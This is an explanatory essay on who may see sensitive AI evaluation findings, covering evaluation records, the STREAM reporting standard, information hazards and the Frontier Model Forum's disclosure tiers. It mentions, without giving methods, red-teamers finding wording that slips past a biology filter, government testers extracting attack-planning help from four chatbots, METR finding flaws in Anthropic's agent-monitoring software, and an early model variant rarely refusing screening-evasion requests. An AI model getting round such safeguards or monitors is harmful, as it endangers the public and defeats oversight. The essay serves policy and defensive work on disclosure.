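# Restricted Access to Sensitive AI Evaluation Findings

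## What an evaluation record contains and who may see it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. Companies that build advanced models run evaluations before and after release, and so do government institutes and independent laboratories. The results influence whether a company releases a model and with what protections. Outsiders learn of the results mostly from documents the company writes.

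Some evaluation findings are unsafe or unfair to publish. A biology test may include correct answers to questions about growing a dangerous virus, and a test of safeguards may produce a working method for getting past them. Other records contain the scores of named people or details of how a company trains its models. Under restricted access, only some audiences can see this material. People disagree about who should have access, and about how everyone else can check the part they do see.

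### Three ways to test a model

The *Issue Brief* on types of safety evaluation from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes three methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that every model is given and graded on in the same way, usually by software, so the scores are comparable. A red-team exercise is less structured. People play the attacker and try one approach after another to find harmful abilities or gaps in the safeguards. A controlled trial measures how well people perform a task with different tools. For example, one group might get an AI model and another only web search, and both would attempt steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the model adds, which researchers call uplift.

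The contents of an evaluation record depend on the method. A benchmark record contains questions that someone can reuse and a later model can memorize. A record of a successful red-team exercise contains a working attack, and a trial record contains data about people.

It also matters whether the safeguards were on. Evaluators turn them off in a maximal capability evaluation to find the upper limit of what the model can do, and leave them on in a safeguard evaluation to find out how much they fail to block.

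### An invented biology test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone with an undergraduate biology degree fix failed laboratory experiments on viruses. (This example and its numbers are invented.) Six virologists write 400 questions, each describing a failed experiment and asking for the likely cause. The developer keeps 100 for the final score and uses the rest for practice runs. Twelve other virologists, who are promised anonymity, answer the 100 scoring questions and average 45 percent.

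Before testing the model, the developer records that a score clearly below 45 percent will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, recommends setting such thresholds in advance, because a developer who sets one after testing can choose it to get the conclusion they want.

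With safeguards off and default settings, the model scores 31 percent. The developer then spends two weeks improving the instructions and adds a literature-search tool, and the score rises to 62 percent. This work is called elicitation, and it aims to draw out a model's full ability in a test. The developer then switches the safeguards back on and gives four biologists a week to get around them. They find a way of wording requests that the filter does not catch. The developer concludes that the model has expert-level skill and delays release until engineers have repaired the filter.

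By the Frontier Model Forum's classification of biology tests, these questions concern the "build" step of making a weapon, which comes after acquiring materials and before releasing an agent. The evaluation record is everything the test leaves behind:

| Layer | In the invented test | Who could use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Can the model rescue a novice's failed virus work? | The public, to learn which danger the developer looked for |
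| Threat model | The kind of attacker, the virus, the steps at which novices fail | Biosecurity experts, to judge whether the questions fit the danger; an attacker, as a plan with the hard parts marked |
| Method in outline | 100 scored questions, grading rules, twelve virologists for comparison | Researchers, to judge how much a score can prove |
| Questions and answers | 400 failed experiments, each with its diagnosis | Other developers, to test their own models; an attacker, as a manual; anyone training a model, to raise its score |
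| Participants' data | Names, careers and individual scores | A statistician, to check the comparison group; a stranger, to identify or pressure the virologists |
| Elicitation | Instructions, search tool, settings tried and dropped | A reviewer, to judge whether 62 percent is near the model's limit; a competitor or an attacker, to get the same performance |
| Transcripts and logs | Every prompt, answer and grade | A reviewer, to find grading errors and cheating; an attacker, to read the good answers |
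| Scores and analysis | 31 and 62 percent, margins of error, results by topic | Governments, to prepare; an attacker, to learn where the model is strong |
| Weaknesses found | The wording that the filter misses | The developer's engineers, to repair it; other developers, to look for the same gap; an attacker, to use it that day |
| Conclusion | Expert-level skill; release waits for the repair | Anyone affected by the release |

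Logs make up the largest part of an evaluation record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to keep complete inputs and outputs, the reasoning of any model used for grading, the exact model version, the version of the test code and all settings. It also recommends recording the settings they tried and discarded. Without these details, a later reader may be unable to interpret the logs.

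How sensitive a layer is can depend on the result. Another Frontier Model Forum *Issue Brief*, which sorts the layers of biology tests into three tiers of disclosure, treats the name of the tested model as public unless the test exposed a weakness that could significantly raise the risk of biological harm. The experts who contributed to the brief could not agree on elicitation. Many wanted it public, but without a consensus the brief put it in the middle tier and suggested that developers might still publish some details, such as the number of hours they spent.

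A layer can also be shared in part through redaction, which removes specific content from a document before a wider audience sees it. McCaslin and colleagues give a model example, a question about altering a pathogen with the pathogen, the gene and about 600 words of protocol blacked out. Readers can still see the form of the question, the length of a good answer and how difficult the question is relative to the others (54th percentile). They can judge what kind of test it was, but not whether the answer key was right. A redaction is material if the missing content is relevant to whether the report's conclusion holds.

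### What outsiders usually get

The public rarely sees the record itself. Instead, it sees a model report, also called a model card or system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. These reports vary widely in length, even within one release. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, Google's model card for Gemini 4 is 14 pages long and the separate safety and security report is 217.

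A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer makes a case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose overall. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organized as numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and has a section on the scope of its redactions. Developers use test results as premises in these reports, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has to check the evaluation record.

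Published results usually leave out part of the evaluation record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined over 100,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers none. The sample includes mathematics and coding tests as well as tests on dangerous subjects, so fear of misuse cannot explain much of the gap. Much of the information is missing because nobody wrote it up for publication.

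### Audiences and grounds for withholding

The developer's own staff are the smallest audience, and even among them a company may show a working attack only to the engineers who must fix the vulnerability. Other developers may need the same warning, since their models may share the weakness. An independent reviewer reads the findings on behalf of people who cannot see them. A government body may have powers to act on what it learns. An expert network, such as a group of vetted biosecurity researchers, can criticise the method. The last audience is the public, which includes journalists, customers and attackers. A trusted recipient is anyone who gets non-public findings under conditions. Sharing findings this way is already common. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers share many details of their tests with outside bodies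 such as national AI safety institutes.

There are six usual grounds for keeping a finding from one of these audiences.

- **Misuse.** True information can spread to someone who uses it to do harm, which is an information hazard. Publication can also point malicious people to a possibility they had overlooked, an attention hazard. The questions in the invented test are an information hazard; the bare news that the model is good at rescuing virus cultures may be an attention hazard.
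- **Security of systems.** Some tests examine the company's own defences. In March 2026 METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the software with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recount. A full description of an unrepaired flaw would help an intruder.
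- **Privacy.** The twelve virologists agreed to answer questions, not to have strangers rank them by name.
- **Trade secrets.** Training data and elicitation techniques are worth money to a competitor.
- **Legal duty.** A contract, a court order or secrecy law may forbid disclosure. Law can also compel it.
- **Keeping the test usable.** Once questions are public, they tend to end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then mean little.

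The last ground has led evaluators to take precautions. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, tests volunteered models on blind data in a sequestered environment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an OpenAI evaluation for which the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support its hypothesis. Publishing those results would spoil the test and disclose other people's unpublished research.

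Each ground for restricting access applies to some audiences and not others. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep the invented test's questions from the public, but hardly from the developer, who needs them to fix the model. The risk of contamination is a reason to keep them from developers above all, because they train the models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), therefore separates the public, trusted actors and the developer, and suggests that impartial third parties hold back part of a test set. A developer who says only that a finding is "sensitive" has not explained why a particular reader may not see it. Nobody lists embarrassment as a ground, though it is an obvious motive, and Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control so that companies cannot redact a finding merely because it is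 unfavourable.

### Published, withheld or never run

In the invented test, the developer has four options for the red-team week. It can run the exercise and publish what the biologists found. It can run the exercise and withhold the finding with notice, which means stating publicly that the finding exists, that the company is holding it back, and for what kind of reason. It can run the exercise and withhold the finding silently, so that the model report has no section on it. Or it can never run the exercise.

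Some evaluators withhold material with notice, telling readers what kind of material is missing. Investigators for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026 and obtained information useful for an attack from each in under 12 hours. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the published report omits the prompts and the methods for getting round safeguards, and does not name individual platforms in its detailed findings. Material can also be withheld pending review. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum announced a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats whose release was awaiting an information hazard review.

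Silent withholding becomes known only when someone discloses it, so the clear examples are old and come from other industries. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A reader with only the model report cannot tell whether a developer silently withheld a test's results or never ran the test. How strongly a missing result should count as evidence of either depends on how often developers run such tests and how often they publish the results.

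In a fifth case, which can overlap with the others, the developer might run the test too weakly to support its conclusion. Suppose it had stopped at 31 percent, with default settings and no search tool, and reported that the model lacked expert-level skill. The score would be accurate and the rule properly applied, but the conclusion would be false. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this error and of the opposite one, in which evaluators tune a model on the questions they later score and so overstate its ability. Testing only with safeguards on can also mislead, because the model will look safer than it would be if somebody bypassed them. Readers cannot detect any of these faults from the score alone. They also need to see the elicitation layer, on which the Forum's experts could not agree.

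### Access to findings and access to the model

Permission to read about a model is separate from permission to use it. The GAO's investigators worked covertly on widely used services and produced their own findings. By contrast, anyone can read OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which names the biology tests the company ran. Its section on safeguards includes a heading for trust-based access, which suggests that not every user has the same access to the model.

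According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before release, including a variant with no biological safeguards. Another early variant, tested with the outer filters off, rarely refused requests about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November. The model was released on 17 November, and the public had access to it for about two weeks before SecureBio published a summary of its findings on 2 December.

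### Four positions

One view is that evaluators should publish the record by default and justify each piece they withhold. Supporters of tiered access would publish the question, an outline of the method and the main result, and share hazardous details only with vetted recipients who need them. A third group wants developers to give their full findings to governments in confidence, because governments can act on a danger without publicizing it. A fourth group would have independent reviewers read everything and tell the public whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion.

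## The case for publishing by default

A company that tests its own model would like a reassuring result, and its staff often work against a release date. To counter these pressures, supporters of publication by default want safety claims about AI models to be checked as they are in medicine. A researcher who claims that a drug is safe publishes the design of the trial, the number of patients and the margin of error, and rivals look for mistakes. If they find none, the claim becomes more believable.

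### What outsiders have caught

One of the clearest examples concerns virology. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's questions about laboratory problems. The older model o1 had also scored 59 percent, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 for o1. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti describe the case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and think the first version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI had not ignored any official instructions, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3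 report. To correct the comparison, SecureBio needed access to both models, which a published report does not provide.

Published scores are sometimes enough for outsiders to spot a possible problem with an evaluation method. OpenAI released chemical and biological scores for o1 with and without its safeguards, and the version with safeguards did better on two tests. McCaslin and colleagues take this as a hint that training a model to stop refusing can make it less capable. If they are right, evaluators who remove the safeguards to find the upper limit of a model's ability may underestimate that limit. Outsiders could not have raised this concern if OpenAI had published scores for only one version.

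Test questions can be wrong too. On several public biology benchmarks, models' scores have stopped rising well short of 100 percent, which suggests errors in the answer keys. Scores are also hard to check against other sources. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in about half the cases. Such a gap can come from a mistake or from different settings, and readers cannot tell which unless both parties publish their settings.

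Publication also gives other people time to prepare. If a developer publishes that it expects its next model to reach a dangerous level of skill within months, suppliers of laboratory materials can tighten their controls. McCaslin and colleagues think this matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer often cannot reverse the release. They also cite industries that vouched for the safety of their own products. Tobacco companies used flawed research to promote smoking as safe for decades, and Volkswagen manipulated its diesel cars' emissions tests.

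### The STREAM standard

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues released in August 2025, turns the vague demand to "publish the evidence" into 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The three lead authors each drafted a version, starting from a checklist that Righetti had used on earlier reports, and then merged the drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tried a late version on two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

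A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. It counts as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. The information must be in the model report itself, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. For example, a developer gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

Developers should print at least one question from each test with a sample answer, and state whether it is typical. They should also give the number of questions, explain how they selected those questions if they used only part of a test, and say who wrote and checked the answer key. If an AI model did the grading, readers need to know which one and how closely it agreed with human experts, because researchers have found that automated graders favour answers from models of their own family.

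At a minimum, developers should list the elicitation methods they used. Full credit also requires details such as the prompts and how staff designed them, the tools, the limits on time and computing, and the data used for any extra training. Developers must also identify the exact version they tested and the safeguards that were active, since an early version may be weaker than the one they release.

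A score of 60 percent means little without a human baseline, which shows how people do on the same questions. Developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the time, tools and pay they received. Publishing these details can help the developer, because rushed or poorly motivated experts score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing each new model only with the last one is risky, because small gains can add up to a high absolute level of skill that these comparisons don't show.

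Developers should state their conclusion, which tests influenced it most, and what results would have changed it. They should also disclose whether they wrote down those conditions in advance, how they expect performance to change over the next three to six months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. In one invented example, three of the eight safety team members dissent, and the company explains their objections and what it did about them.

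STREAM lets developers omit material that they believe would endanger national security, reveal proprietary methods or otherwise be inappropriate to publish, and still receive full credit. To do so, they must state in the report that they shared that specific information with an independent party, such as a national AI safety institute, and that party must provide a statement about it. They do not need any such statement to omit details that would identify individual graders. STREAM also shows how to mention a test without describing it. In its example, an invented company discloses that it assessed 12 threat scenarios, says that it cannot report them in detail because of information hazards, and explains how they affected its conclusion.

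The grounds for omission are broad, and a developer could use them to withhold a trade secret as easily as a virus protocol. But the developer would still have to show the withheld material to someone outside the company.

### Three reports compared with the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote the STREAM standard, applied it in October 2025 to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, though only one made the initial assessment for Gemini. All three authors settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object. The reports came out before the standard, so the companies could not have followed it. The reports were also among the most detailed of the time, and a random sample would probably have scored worse.

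OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues then took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. By that measure, the companies had fully met eight of 23 criteria and partly met another eight. No company had even partly met the other seven.

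A missing baseline can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version and Gemini the easier one, so the comparison with experts is biased in Gemini's favor.

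The gaps differ in how well a fear of misuse could explain them:

| Detail | What the three companies published | Could hazard explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Example question and answer | None | In part, though a redacted example is possible |
| Full account of elicitation | None; some basic information | In part; commercial value is another explanation |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | None in concrete form | Hardly |
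| Human scores on the virology test | OpenAI and Anthropic gave them, Google DeepMind did not | No; they were already public |
| Margins of error on the virology test | Google DeepMind gave them, OpenAI and Anthropic did not | No |
| Effect of changing a test's format | OpenAI explained it for a laboratory protocol test but not for the virology test | No |

The gaps in the last three rows are the easiest to judge, and they look like the result of haste or habit. Nobody has suggested that publishing a margin of error would help a terrorist, and in each case either a competitor had published the same kind of detail or the company had done so itself for another test.

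Publishing example questions is harder to justify. Releasing a whole test risks misuse and contamination, but a single redacted question carries much less risk, and OpenAI published one in 2024. A similar example would have helped readers of the Claude Opus 4 report, in which Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers cannot tell from the description whether Claude had to recall facts or plan a sequence of steps.

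Elicitation details are the strongest case for withholding something. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists scaffolding methods (the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools) among the details that could cause harm if they leaked, along with specific pathogens and weaknesses in safeguards. But some elicitation details are harmless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) discloses that biology tests on the model Beam used the highest available reasoning effort and allowed up to 65,536 tokens (units of text) per call. It also explains how another model identified refusals. Beam's developers rated its effect on biological risk as limited, so they may have had less to hide than the developer of a stronger model, but a token limit would hardly help an attacker in either case.

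Hazard does little to explain why companies leave out the conditions that would change their conclusions. These conditions describe how a company makes decisions, and an attacker gains almost nothing from them. Reed and colleagues explain the omission more sympathetically, saying that companies weigh many kinds of evidence together and find it hard to commit to a rule in advance. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests without saying how they would combine. A developer can handle this by publishing an indicative list of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, while keeping the right to revise the list.

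### Disclosure in 2026

Reed and colleagues' finding that no model report meets the STREAM criteria is based on reports from 2025, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) still cites the finding as a sign that readers cannot compare developers. More recent measurements cover more companies in less depth.

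The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai an F. The same three companies led on information sharing with higher grades, a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The risk assessment grade reflects both the quality of a company's testing and what it discloses, so an F could reflect poor testing, poor disclosure or both.

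The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (late 2025) lists what eight companies had each disclosed about a flagship model in four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and scheming. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported tests in all four. The other five had disclosed nothing about automated AI research. Meta stated that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors with weapons of mass destruction, but it gave no method or scope, so even readers who trust Meta can learn little from the statement.

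Reporting on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, is even sparser. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers identified 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Testing the underlying model, however thoroughly, does not show how it behaves once it has tools and permission to act.

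It is less clear whether disclosure is improving or declining overall. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average company scored 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before, on a transparency index that covers training data and environmental effects as well as risk. But according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers had also made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Those two received 14 points each and share no information about their models' risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The fall in the average therefore overstates how much any one company cut back, although some did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its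 computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. Fear of misuse is unlikely to explain that change.

Together, these measurements show a large difference between a few leading developers and everyone else. The leaders publish many scores and a fair amount about their methods, so they could add most of what they still leave out with little effort. For several other companies, the first step would be to publish a description of even one dangerous-capability test.

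### Scores without an argument

Readers can have a complete set of scores and still not know why a model is supposed to be safe. In an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, reposted under the Chinese title *AI安全指数*, one reviewer complained that the reasoning connecting a test to a risk, along with its limitations, was "usually absent" from model reports. Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) added that companies do not adequately test external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test.

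In the invented biology test, the model beat virologists at diagnosing failed experiments on paper. A novice with the model might be able to grow a virus, or might still fail for lack of laboratory practice. Publishing all 400 questions would not show which is true. The developer would have to explain why it thinks written diagnosis predicts laboratory success, and ideally cite a trial in which people tried both.

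Vague thresholds cause a similar difficulty. If a company will add protections once a model provides "significant" help to an attacker, readers cannot tell from a published score whether the model has reached that point. In its 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. It found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a release decision.

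STREAM addresses part of this because its criteria cover the threat model, the decision rule and the evidence behind the conclusion. But it grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can meet the standard with badly flawed tests if the report contains enough detail to reveal the flaws, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Critics of bare scores therefore have reason to ask developers to publish more, and to prioritize arguments over data. Developers can publish most of that reasoning safely because it concerns what a test can prove, not how to make a weapon.

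### Where the argument stops working

A developer can publish much of the evaluation record with little risk, including the research question, the type of attacker it had in mind, the number and format of the questions, the graders' qualifications, the model version, the safeguards in place, average scores with margins of error, group scores for human experts, the decision rule and any dissent. An attacker would learn roughly how strong the model is, which may occasionally be a useful lead, but would get no instructions. Publishing these details also wouldn't spoil the test for later models. Publishing this part of the record by default seems right to me, but only if the default allows a rare exception for an unusually alarming score.

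A developer can also disclose that sensitive tests exist without publishing them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework to a model called Code World Model, separates public tests from private ones. It describes the most sensitive group as private tests of workflows that correspond directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Readers learn what kind of evidence is missing, though they cannot judge its quality.

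The case for openness is weakest for answer keys, full transcripts and working methods of getting past safeguards, because outsiders would have to read the dangerous material itself to check it for mistakes. They could suspect errors in public biology benchmarks because they had the questions and could run many models on them. A private test on pathogens may contain just as many errors, but anyone who could check the answers could also use them.

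Fuller reports do little against a company willing to deceive. Volkswagen's emissions test results were false, and they would have been just as false in a longer report. Catching that kind of deception requires access to the product, which SecureBio had when it retested o3, or to the original logs. STREAM's criteria for individual tests apply only to tests that appear in the report. A developer that describes three reassuring tests in full can outscore one that describes ten tests less carefully, even if the first developer left out a fourth test with an alarming result.

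## The case for withholding hazardous detail

The case for withholding applies to the answer keys, detailed threat models and working attacks that would help an attacker as much as a critic. It does not require keeping whole evaluations secret. A developer who wants the withheld parts checked has to share them with selected reviewers.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) sorted the risks of spreading true information by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous, because a well-prepared person can work out the details; Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps an imitator, as with the first nuclear bomb.

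An attention hazard can arise from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods for a good one, so anyone who points to a potent method shortens the search. Bostrom argued that this applies to defenders too, because the better they focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. Neither case required anyone to leak a method. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*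 (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that al-Qaeda turned to articles in leading journals for methods, built a rudimentary laboratory and began growing anthrax bacteria, though it never carried out the large-scale release it had planned.

Secrecy can also draw attention. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable, and public disputes over whether to publish a paper make more people aware of it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Withholding therefore works best when people decide on it early and quietly, which is hard to reconcile with wanting developers to announce what they withhold.

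### How much a single fact adds

A fact that is dangerous in principle can make almost no difference in practice, so Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much it adds to what is already widely available. They compare a biological attack to a puzzle, in which one piece matters less when many others are missing. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and it may be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down.

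Whether to withhold an easily discovered fact also depends on the likely attackers. If they are few and highly capable, they will probably discover it themselves, so hiding it mainly hampers defenders. If they are many and less capable, most of them may be unable to discover it without help. Lewis and colleagues would usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

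Case studies by Lewis and colleagues show mistakes both in publishing and in withholding. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that adding an immune-system gene to mousepox produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the same change would let smallpox escape its vaccine. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. The paper also prompted work on drugs against smallpox. But Lewis and colleagues think it gave a motivated attacker a large part of what they would need, and that the arguments for publishing have to be stronger when the possible catastrophe is that large.

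In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. Because no treatment was known, they left the genetic sequence out of their papers. This kept the sequence from attackers, but it also limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, contradicting the original report. Withholding can delay the correction of many AI evaluation findings in the same way, because the people best placed to catch a mistake are among those who cannot see the data.

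A harder choice arose in 2011, after two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Publishing the mutations could help someone build a dangerous strain, but withholding them would hamper the people who monitor wild strains for the same mutations. A US advisory board recommended against publication, and seven years later Lewis and colleagues still described the arguments as largely unresolved.

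From cases like these they draw the general aim of disclosing information in whatever way most favours good actors over bad ones. That often means something between publishing and hiding it, such as checking who gets access. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish similarly argue that, for some biological ideas, telling one key researcher secures nearly all the benefit and avoids most of the risk.

### How a test can become a guide

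People who write a biology evaluation look for knowledge that novices lack. They begin by asking where an attack would stall, because questions about easy steps reveal little about danger. They drop questions that anyone could answer with a web search. Then they pay experts to write down and check answers that laboratories often pass on only by word of mouth. Each step improves the test but also makes the question set more useful to someone planning an attack.

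The invented biology test has 400 questions about failed virus experiments. Someone with enough time might find most of the diagnoses scattered through papers and lab manuals. The test collects them in one file, and six virologists have vouched for the answers.

An attacker could use results by topic to decide which steps to hand over to the model. The wording that gets past the filter is more useful to them. Lewis and colleagues warn that information is especially hazardous when it can replace something the attacker lacks, and this wording can replace an expert. With it, an attacker could get answers from a model that scored 62 percent on questions where virologists averaged 45 percent.

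Publishing the model's answers adds little hazard when the model is already available to everyone without safeguards, because anyone can ask it the same questions. Publishing the answer key would still add some, because the model gets 38 percent of the diagnoses wrong and a novice cannot tell which ones.

None of this shows how often published detail helps anyone do harm. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can cause harm but did not try to measure them. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information are so large.

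### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (18 March 2025) lists 18 items that an evaluation may contain and assigns each to a public, trusted or private tier. It starts from a precautionary position, under which an item goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information or attention hazard.

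The table applies the scheme to the invented test. The last column shows which items the brief marks as dependent on the result.

| Tier | Item | In the invented test | Can the result move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | Can the model rescue a novice's failed virus work? | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | Virology | No |
| Public | Methods in outline | 400 questions, of which 100 count towards the final score; one sample with the virus blacked out | No |
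| Public | Methods and results of public benchmarks (two items) | None, because the questions are private | No |
| Public | Participant profiles | Twelve virologists, with their training | No |
| Public | Models tested | The model's name | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | A harmless question of the same type | Yes |
| Public | Method of analysis | Grading rules and margins of error | Yes |
| Public | Main findings | 31 and 62 percent, against 45 for the virologists; overall risk level | Yes |
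| Public | Limitations | Diagnosis on paper may not predict success in a laboratory | No |
| Trusted | Full threat model | The attacker, the virus and the steps at which novices fail | Yes |
| Trusted | Methods in depth | How the authors chose and checked the questions | No |
| Trusted | Detailed analysis | Results by topic and what they imply for a real attack | Yes |
| Trusted | Model enhancements (elicitation) | The improved instructions and the search tool | Yes |
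| Private | Specific vulnerabilities | The wording that the filter misses | Yes |
| Private | Training data | None, because the developer did no extra training | No |
| Private | Private datasets | All 400 questions and answers | No |

The trusted tier covers government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers and third parties who help with sharing. The private tier is narrower. It covers whoever is responsible for guarding against the risk, which can include an outside evaluator or a national security body as well as the developer.

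Developers can share part of some sensitive information and withhold the rest. A developer can tell a trusted network that a model has an exploitable weakness without identifying the model or revealing the method. It can announce that it left virology out of its training data without describing the rest. For threats of very large magnitude, the Frontier Model Forum would keep the full threat model mostly private, even from trusted contacts. It also wants the methods of uplift studies to be shared only within trusted networks or kept private.

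The scheme does not cover two parts of the invented record. The first is the participants' names and individual scores, which raise privacy concerns, not biological risk. The second is the transcripts and logs, even though they are the largest part of the record. Transcripts of good answers presumably belong with the answer key. Transcripts of useless answers could be shared much more widely, but an expert would first have to read all the transcripts to separate the two.

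### When the result changes the audience

The brief marks eight of the 18 items as dependent on the result. Its footnotes allow similar flexibility on two more, the exact biological subfield and the participants' profile. A developer following the scheme therefore cannot say in advance exactly what it will publish.

In the invented test, the developer has an unreleased model with expert-level skill and a vulnerability in its filter. Under the brief, findings that reveal an exploitable vulnerability should stay private until it is fixed. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish only the overall level of risk. At first, the public might learn only that the model is high-risk, not the 62 percent figure. Once engineers fixed the filter, the developer would have less reason to withhold the scores.

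The guidance is less clear for a model that people are already using. One passage favours naming a publicly available model, even when this adds to the hazard, because outside security experts can then help to fix the problem. A later passage advises against publishing which model was tested if it has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. The two passages conflict when a released model has a serious, unrepaired flaw. The public also has most at stake in this case, because the danger already exists and customers could stop using the model if it were named.

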